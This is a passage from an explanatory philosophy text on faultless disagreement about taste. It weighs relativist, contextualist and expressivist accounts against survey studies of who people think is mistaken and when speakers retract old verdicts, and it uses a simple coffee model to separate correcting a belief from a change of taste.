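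Their evidence that taste words express attitudes includes an example from the linguist Christopher Potts. Chuck thinks his red vases are ugly and tells Edna that she can have one. Edna, who loves them, later announces, "Chuck said that I can have one of his lovely vases!" Although she is reporting what Chuck said, "lovely" expresses her attitude and not his. "Fun" would work the same way if she reported that he was letting her ride on one of his "fun" roller coasters. On their theory, Yvonne and Wendy disagree because they refuse to share a perspective. Yvonne's attitude commits her to a perspective from which roller coasters are fun, and Wendy's commits her to one from which they are not.

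The combination deals with several of expressivism's difficulties. Taste judgements express propositions, so they have an ordinary logic and people can call them true or false. Kölbel's proof doesn't show that Yvonne or Wendy is wrong by her own standard, because it can't combine what is true by one standard with what is true by another.

Parity remains a problem, because Yvonne, judging by her own standard, still has to call Wendy's belief false. Berškytė and Stevens agree with MacFarlane that she cannot coherently add that Wendy's belief is true. They answer that an unbiased spectator could say that the two women disagree and that both their beliefs are true. But a spectator who has a view about roller coasters will also find one of the beliefs false by her own standard. She can call both true only by judging each by the standard of the woman who holds it, and even that does not help Yvonne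 regard Wendy's opinion as equal to her own. A pure expressivist can say that Yvonne and Wendy simply like different things, but then has to explain why they call each other's opinions false.

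## What people say when asked who is mistaken

Philosophers on every side of this debate support their theories with claims about what ordinary people would say. Kölbel thinks that people who disagree about sardines don't assume that either of them is mistaken. MacFarlane thinks that adults take back what they said as children about fish sticks. Psychologists, linguists and philosophers have since asked people outside the debate about cases like these.

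### Is one of them right?

Realists about beauty often appeal to common sense. They say that ordinary people assume at most one party to a dispute about beauty can be right, and that facts about beauty would best explain this assumption. Cova and Pain (2012), in *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, tested whether people do assume it. They gave 30 participants in Paris, with an average age of 22, short stories about two friends, Agathe and Ulrich. In one story the friends hear a nightingale, and Agathe calls its song beautiful, but Ulrich says that it definitely isn't. Participants chose one of four answers:

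- One of them is right and the other is not.
- Both are right.
- Both are wrong.
- Neither is right or wrong. It makes no sense to talk of correctness here, and everyone is entitled to their own opinion.

The instructions said that the friends came from different cultures. Otherwise, participants who think beauty is relative to culture might have assumed that the friends shared a culture and chosen the first answer for that reason.

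Each participant read fifteen stories, three of each kind. Three kinds were about the beauty of artworks, natural objects and people. The other two were about plain facts, such as whether Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and simple pleasures, such as whether Brussels sprouts are good. Participants chose the first answer much more often for plain facts than for the other kinds. They did not choose it significantly more often for beauty than for simple pleasures. Another 30 people gave the same pattern of answers about ugliness. With so few participants, Cova and Pain could easily have missed a modest difference between beauty and simple pleasures, but the contrast with plain facts was large.

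People might be less tolerant when their own opinion is at stake. Cova and Pain therefore asked 20 more people to think of a work of art they found beautiful and imagine meeting someone who disagreed. Only two (10 per cent) said that one party would be right and the other wrong. *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?* (Cova, Olivola and colleagues, 2019) reports a much larger study, with over 2,000 respondents in 19 countries. Asked a similar question about something they found very beautiful, 7 per cent said that only one party would be correct. The proportion was higher in the paper's later experiments, which used a revised procedure. Answers also varied between countries, but most people still did not treat their own judgements of beauty as valid for everyone.

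In a 2008 study of moral judgement by Goodwin and Darley, most participants treated comparisons between very unequal artists as matters of opinion. Cova and Pain report that participants could call a statement true, false, or just an opinion or attitude. 84 per cent chose "opinion" for the statement that Shakespeare was a better writer than Dan Brown, and 96 per cent for the statement that Miles Davis was a better musician than Britney Spears. Hume thought that nobody would take seriously a reader who ranked the minor poet Ogilby with Milton, and Baker's impression is that someone who ranks "Three Blind Mice" above Beethoven's Fifth is not faultless. The participants' answers are hard to reconcile with Baker's impression. But participants who called a statement an opinion may still have thought it correct, so people may be more willing to find fault when the things compared are very unequal.

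The fourth answer in Cova and Pain's study, which most participants chose, has a similar problem because it combines a claim about correctness with the claim that everyone is entitled to an opinion. Someone can think that everyone is entitled to an opinion about the age of the earth and that many of those opinions are wrong. A participant who mainly wanted to be tolerant would have been drawn to the fourth answer, whatever they thought about correctness.

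### Spotted, tall and pretty

Foushee and Srinivasan (2017), in *Could both be right?*, asked a simpler question and controlled what each party to the dispute had seen. Their 25 undergraduate participants watched two puppets each look at five objects of an invented kind, such as "pimwits", which were spotted purple cylinders. One puppet saw only short pimwits and the other only tall ones. Both puppets then saw a medium-height pimwit, and one said it was tall while the other said it was not. The participants judged whether each puppet was "wrong" or "could be right".

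All of them said that both puppets could be right about "tall" and about "pretty", but only 24 per cent said so about "spotted". Even that figure is surprisingly high, since the pimwit plainly had spots, and it suggests that people readily grant that someone "could be right".

In a second experiment, with 33 undergraduates, both puppets saw the same objects. The proportion who said that both could be right about "tall" fell to 56 per cent, but for "pretty" it stayed close to 100. Participants often excused a disagreement about height by saying that the puppets had seen different pimwits. They usually explained a disagreement about prettiness by the puppets' tastes, saying for instance that one liked purple or that the other disliked spots. So people can call a disagreement about prettiness faultless without supposing that one party has seen something the other has missed.

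Foushee and Srinivasan tested 71 children aged four to nine and found that they did not respond like adults until eight or nine. *Understanding the truth about subjectivity* reports a similar delay. Six- and eight-year-olds acknowledged that people have different preferences, but they were more likely than adults to say that a single truth could be found about a matter of taste. In a second experiment, seven- and nine-year-olds were less likely than older children to say that a dispute about preference might never be resolved.

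People can therefore know that tastes differ and still think that one party is wrong. An absolutist could say that children correctly hear "tasty" as an ordinary description and later learn that it is polite to be tolerant. Alternatively, children may take years to learn how such words work. These experiments do not distinguish between the two explanations.

### Chocolate, blue cheese and wine experts

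Adults' answers also depend on which food is in dispute. In *Arguing with experts*, Kaiser and Rudin (2021) describe their earlier study, in which participants in the United States read about two people disagreeing over whether a food was delicious. Participants judged the disagreement more faultless for divisive foods, such as blue cheese or anchovies, than for popular ones, such as chocolate or pizza. In an unpublished follow-up, the pattern held whether or not participants shared the majority's opinion of the food. *Faultless disagreement judgments track adults' estimates of population-level consensus over adjective-referent pairs* reports that, for adjectives in general, people's judgements of faultlessness correlated with their estimates of how many people in a hundred would apply the word to the thing, though less closely for words like "pretty".

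These findings fit poorly with Wright's account, which works better for disputes with a few dissenters than for disputes over foods that divide people evenly. Kaiser and Rudin's participants were more inclined to say that someone was mistaken when the dispute was about a food nearly everyone likes. One explanation is that people sometimes take "Chocolate is delicious" to mean that people in general enjoy chocolate. On that reading, someone who denies it is mistaken about other people, even if they dislike chocolate themselves.

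Kaiser and Rudin also tested whether expertise matters. In their study, 84 adults read disputes about wine, beer, paintings and films, either between two experts or between an expert and a novice. Participants rated each dispute from 1, meaning that one person was wrong, to 6, meaning that both could be right. Afterwards they said whether experts' opinions in that field were more valid than other people's. In all four fields, most said that everyone's opinion was equally valid. But those who gave experts more weight rated disputes about wine and art as less faultless than others did. They were also more inclined to think one person was wrong when a wine expert contradicted a novice than when two wine experts disagreed.

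Kaiser and Rudin conclude that the meaning of a word like "tasty" doesn't by itself determine whether people find a dispute faultless. If they are right, philosophers cannot simply infer what "tasty" means from the fact that a dispute seems faultless. Contextualists and relativists could reply that the relevant standard varies, so people may judge a dispute about blue cheese by each speaker's palate and a dispute about wine by the standards of experts. That would fit the results, but any theory in which the standard can vary so freely would be hard to test.

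### Wyatt's argument from the surveys

Wyatt uses the findings on faultlessness, especially Cova and Pain's, to argue that disagreements about taste are not the clashes of belief that absolutists and relativists describe. For Nora and Leo, the argument runs as follows.

1. If Nora believed a proposition about sushi that was not tied to anyone's taste, she would be disposed to call Leo mistaken for believing its negation.
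2. People in Nora's position mostly do not call the other person mistaken.
3. So they mostly do not believe such propositions, and their disagreement is not a clash of such beliefs.

Wyatt only needs the first premise to hold in most cases, because confused or irrational people may not see what their beliefs commit them to. He also accepts that Nora may believe sushi pleases her palate. But that doesn't contradict Leo's belief that it displeases his, so Wyatt looks for the disagreement in their preferences.

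The first premise is plausible if Nora is an absolutist. If she thinks sushi is delicious for everyone, she can't consistently think Leo is right to deny it. Calling his error blameless would not help, because Cova and Pain asked who was right, not who was to blame.

Relativists can resist the argument more easily. Kölbel holds that a mistake is a belief that is false by the believer's own standard, so on his view Nora can believe that sushi is delicious and still say that Leo has made no mistake. The argument is a bigger problem for MacFarlane, because he thinks that Nora must call Leo's belief inaccurate, and few participants said anything like that about people who disagreed with them.

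Foushee and Srinivasan's results also cast doubt on the first premise as a general claim. In their second experiment, every participant judged the pimwit tall. A puppet that had seen the same pimwits denied that it was tall, and over half the participants said the puppet could be right. Wyatt could answer that a belief about what is tall depends on where one draws the line, but this answer does not help against relativism, because a relativist can say much the same about what is delicious.

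The second premise fits the average answers about beauty and about foods that divide people. It is less well supported for chocolate, or for wine when the respondent respects experts. Some philosophers also doubt that a questionnaire can test it. According to Pietroiusti's *Folk Aesthetic Intersubjectivism*, Contesi and colleagues argue that people hold the common-sense belief in a single right answer implicitly and will not affirm it when asked. For example, someone may agree that there is no accounting for taste and then argue about a film as if there were a fact to establish.

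Cova and Pain anticipate this objection and answer that people can have other reasons to argue. If some friends miss a pun, you might explain it because you expect them to laugh once they understand it, without thinking they would be wrong not to laugh. To show that people are implicitly committed to a single right answer, Contesi and colleagues would need to find behaviour that such reasons don't explain. Until they do, Wyatt has a good argument against the absolutist's account of what most people believe about taste, but it doesn't decide between relativism, contextualism and expressivism.

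### Could most people be wrong?

A majority can be wrong about whether a disagreement is faultless. Kölbel's proof that one party must be mistaken relies on premises about truth and belief, not on survey answers. If those premises are true, the people who find no mistake are wrong, just as most people are wrong about some probability puzzles. Cova and Pain accept that their results do not refute realism about beauty. They argue only that realists can no longer claim the support of common sense and must explain why so many people are mistaken.

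Surveys are better evidence about what words mean, because the meaning of "delicious" depends on how people use it. They can also show whether people accept parity. Most people say that neither side is wrong even when someone rejects their *own* judgement of beauty. This is stronger evidence than the same answer from an onlooker, who can easily say that neither Nora nor Leo is wrong. Any theory on which Nora must think Leo's opinion worse than hers has to explain why people who seem to be in her position so rarely say so.

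### When the speaker's own taste has changed

Kneer (2021), in *Predicates of personal taste*, tested MacFarlane's rule that people must take back an earlier taste judgement if it is false by their present taste. The questionnaire used MacFarlane's own example. John, who is five and loves fish sticks, tells his sister Sally that they are delicious. Twenty years later he no longer likes them. Some participants read that Sally says his old statement was false, and others read that she says he is required to take it back. They rated their agreement with her from 1 to 7.

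Most disagreed with Sally. The average was 2.24 for "false" and 2.77 for "required to take back". A parallel story about whether building sandcastles was fun gave similar results. The two stories had 164 participants in total. To test whether a duty to retract might lapse after twenty years, Kneer told 87 people about a man who had stopped liking salmon within a few weeks. The averages were again about 2.5.

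In a third experiment, with 297 participants, Kneer compared these cases with two in which the speaker's taste stayed the same. The averages below combine the stories about fish sticks, sandcastles and salmon.

| The speaker, who called the thing delicious or fun | Agreement that this was false | Agreement that the speaker must take it back |
|---|---|---|
| Liked it then and likes it now | 1.38 | 1.30 |
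| Liked it then but dislikes it now | 1.72 | 2.05 |
| Disliked it then and dislikes it now | 5.96 | 4.25 |

The answers in the second row are much closer to those in the first than to those in the third. If people judged an old statement by the speaker's present taste, they should resemble those in the third.

Assessor relativists think that each person judges by their own standard, so a participant who loves fish sticks should say that John spoke truly, whatever he thinks of them now. But in the third row, participants called the statement false when the speaker had disliked the food, though presumably many of them like salmon. They seem to have judged by the speaker's taste at the time, as contextualists predict. Expressivists could instead say that someone who praises a food he hates is being insincere, and that people may loosely call that "false".

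The ratings for retraction are harder to interpret. Even when participants thought the statement had been false all along, their average agreement that the speaker was required to take it back was close to the midpoint of the scale. Kneer concludes that no rule requires people to retract false assertions, but participants may just have found "required" too strong a word for a remark about fish sticks.

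Kneer (2022), in *Contextualism Versus Relativism*, shows that people answer differently when asked whether retracting a claim is appropriate and whether it is required. The example is not about taste. Sally says that Joe might be in Boston, and then an email arrives in which Joe says he is in Berkeley. Participants agreed that it would be appropriate for Sally to take back what she said (5.75 out of 7), but not that she was required to (3.41). Kneer argues that experimenters should ask about the requirement, because MacFarlane states his rule as one. Wyatt and Ulatowski (2024), in *Taste predicates and retraction data*, agree that judgements about retraction are a proper test of these theories, but find two significant problems in MacFarlane's account of why they matter.

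In *A Direction Effect on Taste Predicates*, Dinges and Zakkou (2020) avoided words like "required" and asked people what they themselves would say. Some of the 289 participants imagined trying a new bubblegum called Yumble, disliking it, and telling a friend that it isn't tasty. In the scenario, they come to like it a few weeks later, and the friend reminds them of what they said. Others imagined the opposite change. Everyone rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to reply that their earlier statement was true, and how likely to reply that it was false.

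People who had come to like Yumble gave "false" a higher average rating than "true", 54 to 38. Those who had come to dislike it gave "true" 47 and "false" 43, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Although these averages are middling, individual opinions were strong, and a typical participant rated one reply more than 50 points above the other. When the original remark was "I don't find Yumble tasty" or "I find Yumble tasty", participants clearly preferred "true", so they had understood the task.

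Dinges and Zakkou suggest that taste judgements are ambiguous. "Yumble isn't tasty" can mean that Yumble isn't tasty by the speaker's standard at the time, as contextualists think, or it can express the relativist's proposition, which a later change of taste can make false. They attribute the difference between the two groups to a tendency to hear criticism in its harsher sense. For example, "It wasn't the best talk I ever heard" usually suggests that the talk was bad. Similarly, people may hear "Yumble isn't tasty" as more than a report of the speaker's own dislike, which would make them more willing to call it false later.

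Kneer thinks the replies were badly worded. When the speaker had gone from disliking Yumble to liking it, the "true" reply was "What I said was true. Still, Yumble is tasty", which sounds confused. He replaced the second sentence with "At the time I didn't find Yumble tasty." His 239 participants then rated the "true" reply above 80 on average and the "false" reply below 25. When another 145 people had to choose between "true", "false" and neither, over three quarters chose "true" and fewer than one in ten chose "false". A third version, in which both replies mentioned the speaker's past and present tastes, gave a similar result.

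Kneer's wording is not neutral either. In his "true" reply, the speaker explains the old statement as a report of what they liked, and Dinges and Zakkou had already found that people stand by such reports. In his third version, even the "false" reply says that Yumble is tasty *to me* now, which is a poor reason for calling a past statement false. Still, the results show that people are comfortable standing by an old verdict when they can explain it by their taste at the time, which is a problem for anyone who thinks they must take it back.

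None of the speakers in these stories was contradicting anyone. John was telling his sister about fish sticks, and the Yumble taster was talking to a friend who had expressed no opinion. But the child in MacFarlane's original example was disagreeing with adults who said fish sticks weren't tasty, and Leo was contradicting Nora when he said sushi wasn't delicious. If Dinges and Zakkou are right about the ambiguity, people should be more likely to give Leo's remark the relativist reading, and so more willing to say he was wrong once he has come to enjoy sushi.

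## What changes when a taste dispute is settled

In the experiments on retraction, participants read that the speaker's taste had changed, but in ordinary life people often hear only the verdicts. Leo used to say that sushi wasn't delicious, and a year later he says that it is. His palate may have changed, he may have been wrong about what he was eating or what he enjoys, or he may have begun to use "delicious" differently. Whether he has corrected an error depends on which of these happened.

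### How disputes about taste end

Some disputes end when someone corrects a factual mistake. Kölbel's Bob, who had forgotten what Mai Zetterling looked like, might change his mind about her looks after seeing a photograph. Bordonaba Plou (2020), in *Coordination of contexts and taste disagreements*, describes how people learn facts as they talk. Two diners in a Thai restaurant disagree about whether their curry is red or green, so one of them asks the waiter. Whoever was wrong should then admit it.

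Facts about food don't always change people's verdicts on it. Bordonaba Plou also quotes an online discussion about whether breadcrumbs improve meatballs. The person who began it regards breadcrumbs as a filler. Other cooks reply that breadcrumbs hold the meat together and soak up juice that would otherwise leak out. The first person twice answers "I know" but still thinks meatballs are fine without them.

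A dispute can also end because someone learns what she really likes. *Disagreeing over Evaluatives*, an article about why people argue over taste and morals, mentions a child who says he doesn't like French fries even though he does. Anyone who has watched him eat them can correct him without asking him to change his taste. Beddor's Bert, who enjoys snails but is deluded into thinking he loathes them, needs the same kind of correction.

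In other cases, the liking itself changes. Suppose Leo really did find raw fish revolting for years and now enjoys it. His old and new verdicts each matched his response at the time he gave them.

Nora and Leo might instead agree on a common standard for "delicious". According to Bordonaba Plou, Stojanovic thinks that someone who insists soybean ice cream is simply delicious, not just delicious to her, means it is delicious by some generally accepted standard. A survey could then show whether she is right. If Nora and Leo decide to call a food delicious when most people enjoy it, and most people turn out to enjoy sushi, Leo will have to call it delicious even though he still can't stand it.

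Bordonaba Plou objects that a survey should not decide taste disputes. Most people would dislike kiviak, an Inuit dish of fermented seabirds, but an Inuit man who loves it can reasonably go on calling it tasty. This is a good reason not to impose the majority's standard on anyone, though two people may still choose to adopt it.

Finally, people may agree only on what to do. Nora and Leo can go to a restaurant that serves both sushi and noodles without either having to change a verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* explains that a disagreement in Stevenson's sense can end because the parties no longer care whether they agree. For example, a couple who remember different dates for their anniversary may stop caring about the date, which ends the dispute even though their beliefs still conflict.

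Giving way in conversation may not settle a dispute either. Bordonaba Plou borrows an idea from the philosopher David Lewis and describes persistent disputes as ones in which each speaker tries to dictate what it is acceptable to say. On this view, the dispute is resolved when one of them takes back their claim. But a guest may take back a rude remark about his host's snails just to keep the peace. If he still thinks they are disgusting, his view conflicts with the host's as much as before.

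### The argument that a disposition must change first

Nora and Leo have both eaten sushi often and know what they like. According to one argument, people in their position can settle their dispute only after one of them becomes disposed to enjoy different things.

1. Neither Nora nor Leo has a false belief that matters to the dispute, and neither lacks relevant evidence.
2. A rational person gives up a belief only after getting new evidence or finding an error.
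3. To settle the dispute, at least one of them must give up a verdict.
4. So, as things stand, they cannot rationally settle it.
5. Something must therefore change first, and the only thing that could is one party's disposition to like or dislike sushi.

Kölbel's description of faultless disagreement supports the first premise. In one of his examples, Olivia thinks Matisse is a better artist than Picasso, Felicity thinks the opposite, and both know the paintings well. Kölbel thinks each may have exactly the view she ought to have, so either would be making a mistake if she changed her mind.

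Pop (2013), in *Making Sense of Faultless Disagreement*, gives a different reason. If you say that a rectangular table is round, someone can take you closer and let you feel the corners. People have no such established method for showing who is right about whether snails taste good, because their verdicts depend on their own sensibilities.

An absolutist will answer that one of the parties may be wrong even if nobody can find out which. That is true, but an error that neither Nora nor Leo can detect gives neither of them a reason to change their mind. The argument therefore still works if the first premise says only that they can't find an error or any further evidence. An absolutist who accepts this weaker premise has to admit that if Leo's palate changes and his verdict changes with it, he may have exchanged a true belief for a false one without being able to tell.

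The first premise also has to cover evidence about other people. Wright's Filippo gave up a taste judgement because nobody else at the table liked the sushi, although he was still enjoying it. This shows that he lacked relevant evidence when he first spoke, so it doesn't refute the second premise. The argument applies to Nora and Leo only if they know how other people respond to sushi.

### Tasting it again

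The last step is the easiest to attack. Leo could taste sushi again, and if he enjoyed it, he would have new evidence. So it might seem that he could rationally change his verdict without any earlier change in his disposition.

Suppose Leo tries some sushi and, to his surprise, enjoys it. This sushi may be better than what he had before, in which case he has learned something about sushi. Or his earlier tastings may have misled him, perhaps because he was always nervous at the dinners where he ate it. In both cases he lacked evidence at the start, so the first premise was false. The remaining possibility is that he has come to like a taste he used to dislike, in which case his disposition changed before his verdict did. If the fish, the circumstances and Leo are all the same as before, he will dislike it again and learn nothing.

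Leo's taste may change long before he notices. He might lose his dislike of raw fish in March and not eat any until June. In April he would still sincerely say that sushi isn't delicious. Enjoying it in June would be evidence that his taste had already changed.

He might also get some evidence without tasting sushi. If he finds in May that he has started to enjoy oysters and raw tuna, he has reason to doubt his old verdict. He could then stop saying that sushi isn't delicious, though it would still be odd for him to call it delicious before trying it. He would then have no verdict that conflicts with Nora's, so the dispute would be over even though they don't yet agree.

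### A new truth without an old error

Relativists raise a different objection, to the second premise. They think Leo's new belief can be correct even though his old one was not a mistake. If Joe stands up between two and three o'clock, someone who believes at two that he is sitting and at three that he isn't has not discovered a mistake. On the relativists' view, Leo can likewise give up a belief that was true by the standard he had when he held it.

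This is a good reason to read the second premise broadly. Evidence that a belief is no longer true is as good a reason to drop it as evidence that it never was. But the objection gives no reason to deny that a disposition must change first. Kölbel uses "perspective" to mean the standpoint from which a person should judge what is true, and he thinks that rules about words like "tasty" limit which perspective someone can have. For example, if anchovies regularly cause a certain emotional response in a person, she may be unable to have a perspective from which they are tasty. Leo can't make "sushi is delicious" true by his own standard just by deciding to believe it. On this account, he has to start responding to sushi differently.

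### A new standard for the same word

A change in the standard for calling food "delicious" is a more serious problem for the argument. Suppose Nora and Leo agree to call a food delicious if most people enjoy it, and they already know that most people enjoy sushi. Leo then gives up his verdict that sushi isn't delicious, although he has learned nothing, found no error and still hates the taste.

An obvious reply is that Leo has answered a different question, since he will still say no if Nora asks whether sushi is delicious in the sense he had in mind last week. But contextualists who think that people argue about taste in order to choose a standard can answer that Nora and Leo were negotiating over how to use the word "delicious". If they were, they have settled their dispute.

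*Disagreeing over Evaluatives* gives a reason to doubt that most disputes about taste are negotiations. People who negotiate over a standard must be prepared to give up their own, but in most of these disputes each person wants to convince the other. MacFarlane suggests that people who argue about taste hope to change each other's attitudes. If Nora hopes to change Leo's attitude, she will be disappointed if he only agrees to use a word differently.

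In one of Bordonaba Plou's examples, it is hard to tell whether the standard has changed. Two people eating sushi in Japan both find it tasty. One then mentions that it is whale meat, and the other says it "isn't tasty anymore". Bordonaba Plou thinks the second diner, who had been following something like MacFarlane's first-hand rule, now makes an exception for protected species. If so, the two have begun to disagree, although she may like the flavour as much as before. We can imagine the disagreement ending if the waiter explained that the sushi was really tuna. She could then call it tasty again, and her liking for the flavour would never have changed.

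*Disagreeing over Evaluatives* describes a similar case differently. A vegetarian learns that some cookies she finds tasty contain animal fat. On this account, moral reasons stop her from acting on her liking, but she doesn't come to find the cookies disgusting. Wright takes a similar view of foie gras. Either description could fit the diner in Japan, since she dismisses her friend's question about the flavour.

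The argument therefore also requires that the parties keep using "delicious" in the same sense. With that condition, it is convincing when two people know the facts about sushi and about their own responses to it. They can then settle their dispute rationally only if at least one of them comes to respond differently.

### Egan's account

The argument treats Leo's verdict and his disposition as separate states, so it needs some account of how they are connected. Egan (2021), in *What Kind of Relativism is Right for You?*, describes a form of relativism that starts with what people think and only then turns to what they say. Many beliefs are about what the world is like, but someone who believes that she is hungry ascribes a property to herself. Two people in the same world can both think "I'm hungry", yet only one of them may be right. Philosophers call such beliefs *de se*, Latin for "about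 oneself".

On Egan's account, beliefs about taste are also *de se*. To sincerely accept that Vegemite is tasty, a person must ascribe to herself something like a disposition to enjoy its taste. Likewise, on this account, to find a film funny is to ascribe to oneself a disposition to be amused by it in suitable circumstances.

On Egan's account, which sounds like contextualism, Leo can't accept what Nora says and go on hating sushi, because accepting it would mean ascribing to *himself* a disposition to enjoy sushi. He could do both if Nora were only describing her own standard, as contextualists think. Whether Leo's belief about himself would be true depends on what he is like, and no fact about sushi alone could make such a belief true for everyone.

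People can be wrong about their own dispositions, so Egan's account allows for two quite different histories behind Leo's change of mind:

- **Self-discovery:** Leo was disposed to enjoy sushi all along, but he believed that he wasn't. His old belief was false when he held it, and he has now corrected it. His disposition hasn't changed.
- **Change of disposition:** Leo was not disposed to enjoy sushi, and he believed correctly that he wasn't. He then became disposed to enjoy it, so the old belief was no longer true of him, and he replaced it when he noticed.

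Leo corrects a false belief in the first history, and in the second he keeps his beliefs up to date. If he changed in March and noticed in June, the second history also includes some self-discovery, because he was wrong about himself for three months.

The difference between the two histories depends on what counts as suitable circumstances. Doerfler's David was too tired to follow a film and wasn't amused by it. If he watches it again when he is fresh and laughs, he seems to have been disposed to find it funny all along. But suppose that Leo comes to enjoy sushi only after eating it twenty times. Someone could say that he was always disposed to enjoy sushi after twenty meals of it, and has now discovered this. In that sense, almost any change of taste would be a discovery. To keep the distinction, we have to restrict suitable circumstances to those in which the person can taste the food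 properly with the palate he already has, excluding any that would change it.

Even with this restriction, an observer may find it hard to tell which history is true. Stevenson had a similar problem separating beliefs from attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts his example of a chess expert who plays a weak opening against a novice. An onlooker can't tell from the move whether the expert thinks it is strong or wants to be kind. Stevenson points out that the expert's belief could vary while his desire stayed the same, and vice versa. The onlooker could therefore test this by watching what the expert plays in a match he is determined to win.

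Nora would need similar evidence about Leo. If he happily ate several pieces at a party last year without knowing what they were, he probably liked sushi already. If he spat out the first piece, his taste has probably changed since. His memory of how sushi used to taste is weaker evidence, because his present opinion may influence it.

Egan's account explains settlement better than it explains disagreement. It allows two people to have incompatible beliefs about taste and both be right, which Egan counts as an advantage over contextualism. But the beliefs "I am hungry" and "I am full" are incompatible in the same way, since nobody could sensibly hold both at once, and a hungry person does not disagree with a full one. A defender could add that people who call a food tasty are proposing that their listeners accept this too, which they don't do when they say they are hungry. That would explain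 disagreements in conversation, but not those between diners who keep their opinions to themselves.

### Kölbel's change of mind

Kölbel uses a change of mind to argue against contextualism. On Monday, a woman believes that Matisse is better than Picasso and that she prefers Matisse. On Tuesday she does some research and looks at paintings, and by Wednesday she no longer thinks that Matisse is better. Looking back, she judges that her first belief was false but that her second was true, because she did prefer him on Monday.

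The simplest contextualist theory can't allow this. If believing that Matisse is better is just believing that one prefers him, she had only one belief on Monday, under two descriptions, and it can't have been both true and false. The contextualist has to say that her Monday belief was true under both descriptions and that her judgement on Wednesday is confused. Kölbel thinks she isn't confused and that the distinction between the two beliefs is worth keeping.

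A contextualist could try to separate the beliefs by choosing a different standard. Perhaps "Matisse is better" means that the experts her society recognises rate him higher. But she might think on Wednesday that the experts did rate Matisse higher on Monday, and still think that he wasn't better. The contextualist would have to say that she is confused about this as well.

The case is strong evidence that people distinguish a verdict from a liking report. It is weaker evidence that they must call an old verdict false when their taste has changed, and the retraction experiments give some reason to doubt that they must. Kölbel also does not say what happened on Tuesday. If the woman discovered that she had confused the two painters' works, a contextualist could explain that she now rejects her old verdict because it rested on a factual error. The case counts against contextualism most clearly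 if she learned no such fact and only came to respond to the paintings differently.

The case also doesn't show that absolutism is wrong, because an absolutist would expect her to call the first belief false too. Kölbel differs from the absolutist over whether she made a mistake, because he judges mistakes by the believer's own perspective. If her perspective changed on Tuesday, her Monday belief is false by her new perspective, but it wasn't a mistake. If her perspective stayed the same and she had misjudged what it favoured, the belief was a mistake.

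### What must change according to each theory

Suppose Leo was right about the facts and his own palate, and he now sincerely calls sushi delicious. The theories describe the change in him as follows.

| Theory | What must change for Leo to call sushi delicious? | Was his old verdict an error? |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutism | His belief about the sushi; a change in his liking may be what prompts it | Yes, if sushi is delicious |
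| Contextualism with a personal standard | His standard, and with it what he says when he uses the word | No, it was true and still is |
| Contextualism with a shared standard | The standard that he and Nora use, or his belief about whether sushi meets it | Only if sushi met the old standard |
| Speaker relativism | His standard, and then his belief | No, it was accurate |
| Assessor relativism | His standard, and then his belief | He broke no rule, but the verdict is inaccurate by his present standard |
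| Egan's account | His disposition, and then his belief about it | No, it was true of him at the time |
| Expressivism | His liking, which his verdict expresses | No, because a liking can't be false |

If Leo had instead been wrong about what he enjoys, every theory would be compatible with his having learned something about himself. Absolutism would still differ, because he couldn't conclude from what he enjoys alone whether sushi is delicious.

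The argument that a disposition must change first doesn't apply to expressivism in quite the same way, because its second premise is about when a rational person gives up a belief, and expressivists don't think Leo's verdict is basically a belief. But they reach a similar conclusion more directly. They think the verdict expresses a liking, so Leo can't sincerely change it until his liking has changed.

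Pop's version of expressivism differs slightly in that she takes these judgements to express dispositional intentions or plans to bring the world into line with what a person values. Accepting someone else's judgement then means adopting their plan, so a person who accepted a judgement contrary to her own would have incompatible plans. This fits moral and political disputes well, because people often have to decide together what to do, but it fits disputes about food less well. A doctor might persuade Leo to eat more raw fish for his health, which would give him a new plan about sushi without changing his verdict on it. Pop could answer that only plans based on his sensibility count, but then settling the dispute would mostly be a matter of changing his sensibility.

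### Two people and a cup of coffee

A simple model makes it easier to see the difference between correcting a belief and changing a taste. Suppose that how much a person likes a coffee depends only on its bitterness and its aroma, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Each person gives each feature a weight, which is positive if they enjoy the feature and negative if they dislike it. Then:

liking = (weight for bitterness × believed bitterness) + (weight for aroma × believed aroma)

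A person calls the coffee delicious if the result is above zero and says it isn't if the result is below zero. Ana and Ben both love a strong aroma, which each weights at +1. They differ on bitterness, which Ana enjoys (+0.5) and Ben dislikes (−1).

In the first version of the story, the coffee has an aroma of 0.6 and a bitterness of 0.3. Ana knows this, so her liking is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.75. Ben thinks the bitterness is 0.8, perhaps because his only cup came from a pot left on the heat. His liking is −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2, and he says the coffee isn't delicious. When Ana corrects him, his liking rises to −0.3 + 0.6 = 0.3, and he agrees that it is delicious.

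In the second version, the aroma is again 0.6, but the bitterness really is 0.8 and both of them know it. Ana's liking is now 0.4 + 0.6 = 1, and Ben's is −0.2 as before. She has no error to correct. But over the following months, bitterness starts to bother Ben much less, and his weight for it shifts from −1 to −0.2. His liking rises to −0.16 + 0.6 = 0.44, and he again agrees with her.

| | Believed bitterness | Ben's weight for bitterness | Ben's liking |
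|---|---|---|---|
| Route 1, before | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Route 1, after | 0.3 | −1 | 0.3 |
| Route 2, before | 0.8 | −1 | −0.2 |
| Route 2, after | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.44 |

Someone who heard only Ben's verdicts on this coffee could not tell the two routes apart, because in both he first denies that it is delicious and later says that it is. His verdict on a different coffee would distinguish them. Suppose the next coffee has a bitterness of 0.9 and an aroma of 0.5, and Ana and Ben both know this. Ana's liking is 0.95. If Ben took the first route, his weight for bitterness is still −1, so his liking is −0.4 and they disagree again. If he took the second, his liking is 0.32 and they still agree.

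Ben's first verdict doesn't show why he disagreed either. In the first version, he could also have reached −0.2 with a correct belief about the bitterness and a much stronger dislike of it (a weight of about −2.67). Ana would then have told him nothing new. To choose a good way to persuade him, she needs to find out whether he has a false belief or a different taste.

The model also clarifies the argument that a disposition must change first. On the first route, Ben's liking for this coffee changes, but his disposition towards bitterness doesn't. The argument doesn't apply here, because he started with a false belief. In one sense he was already disposed to like the coffee, and on Egan's account he learns something about himself when he learns how bitter it is. On the second route, he starts with no false belief or gap in his evidence, and the dispute ends because the weight he gives bitterness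 has changed.

Ben and Ana can settle their dispute without having the same weights or even liking the coffee equally. On the second route, Ben would have called it delicious as soon as his weight rose above −0.75. They might still disagree about whether it is better than another coffee.

### When the taste itself changes

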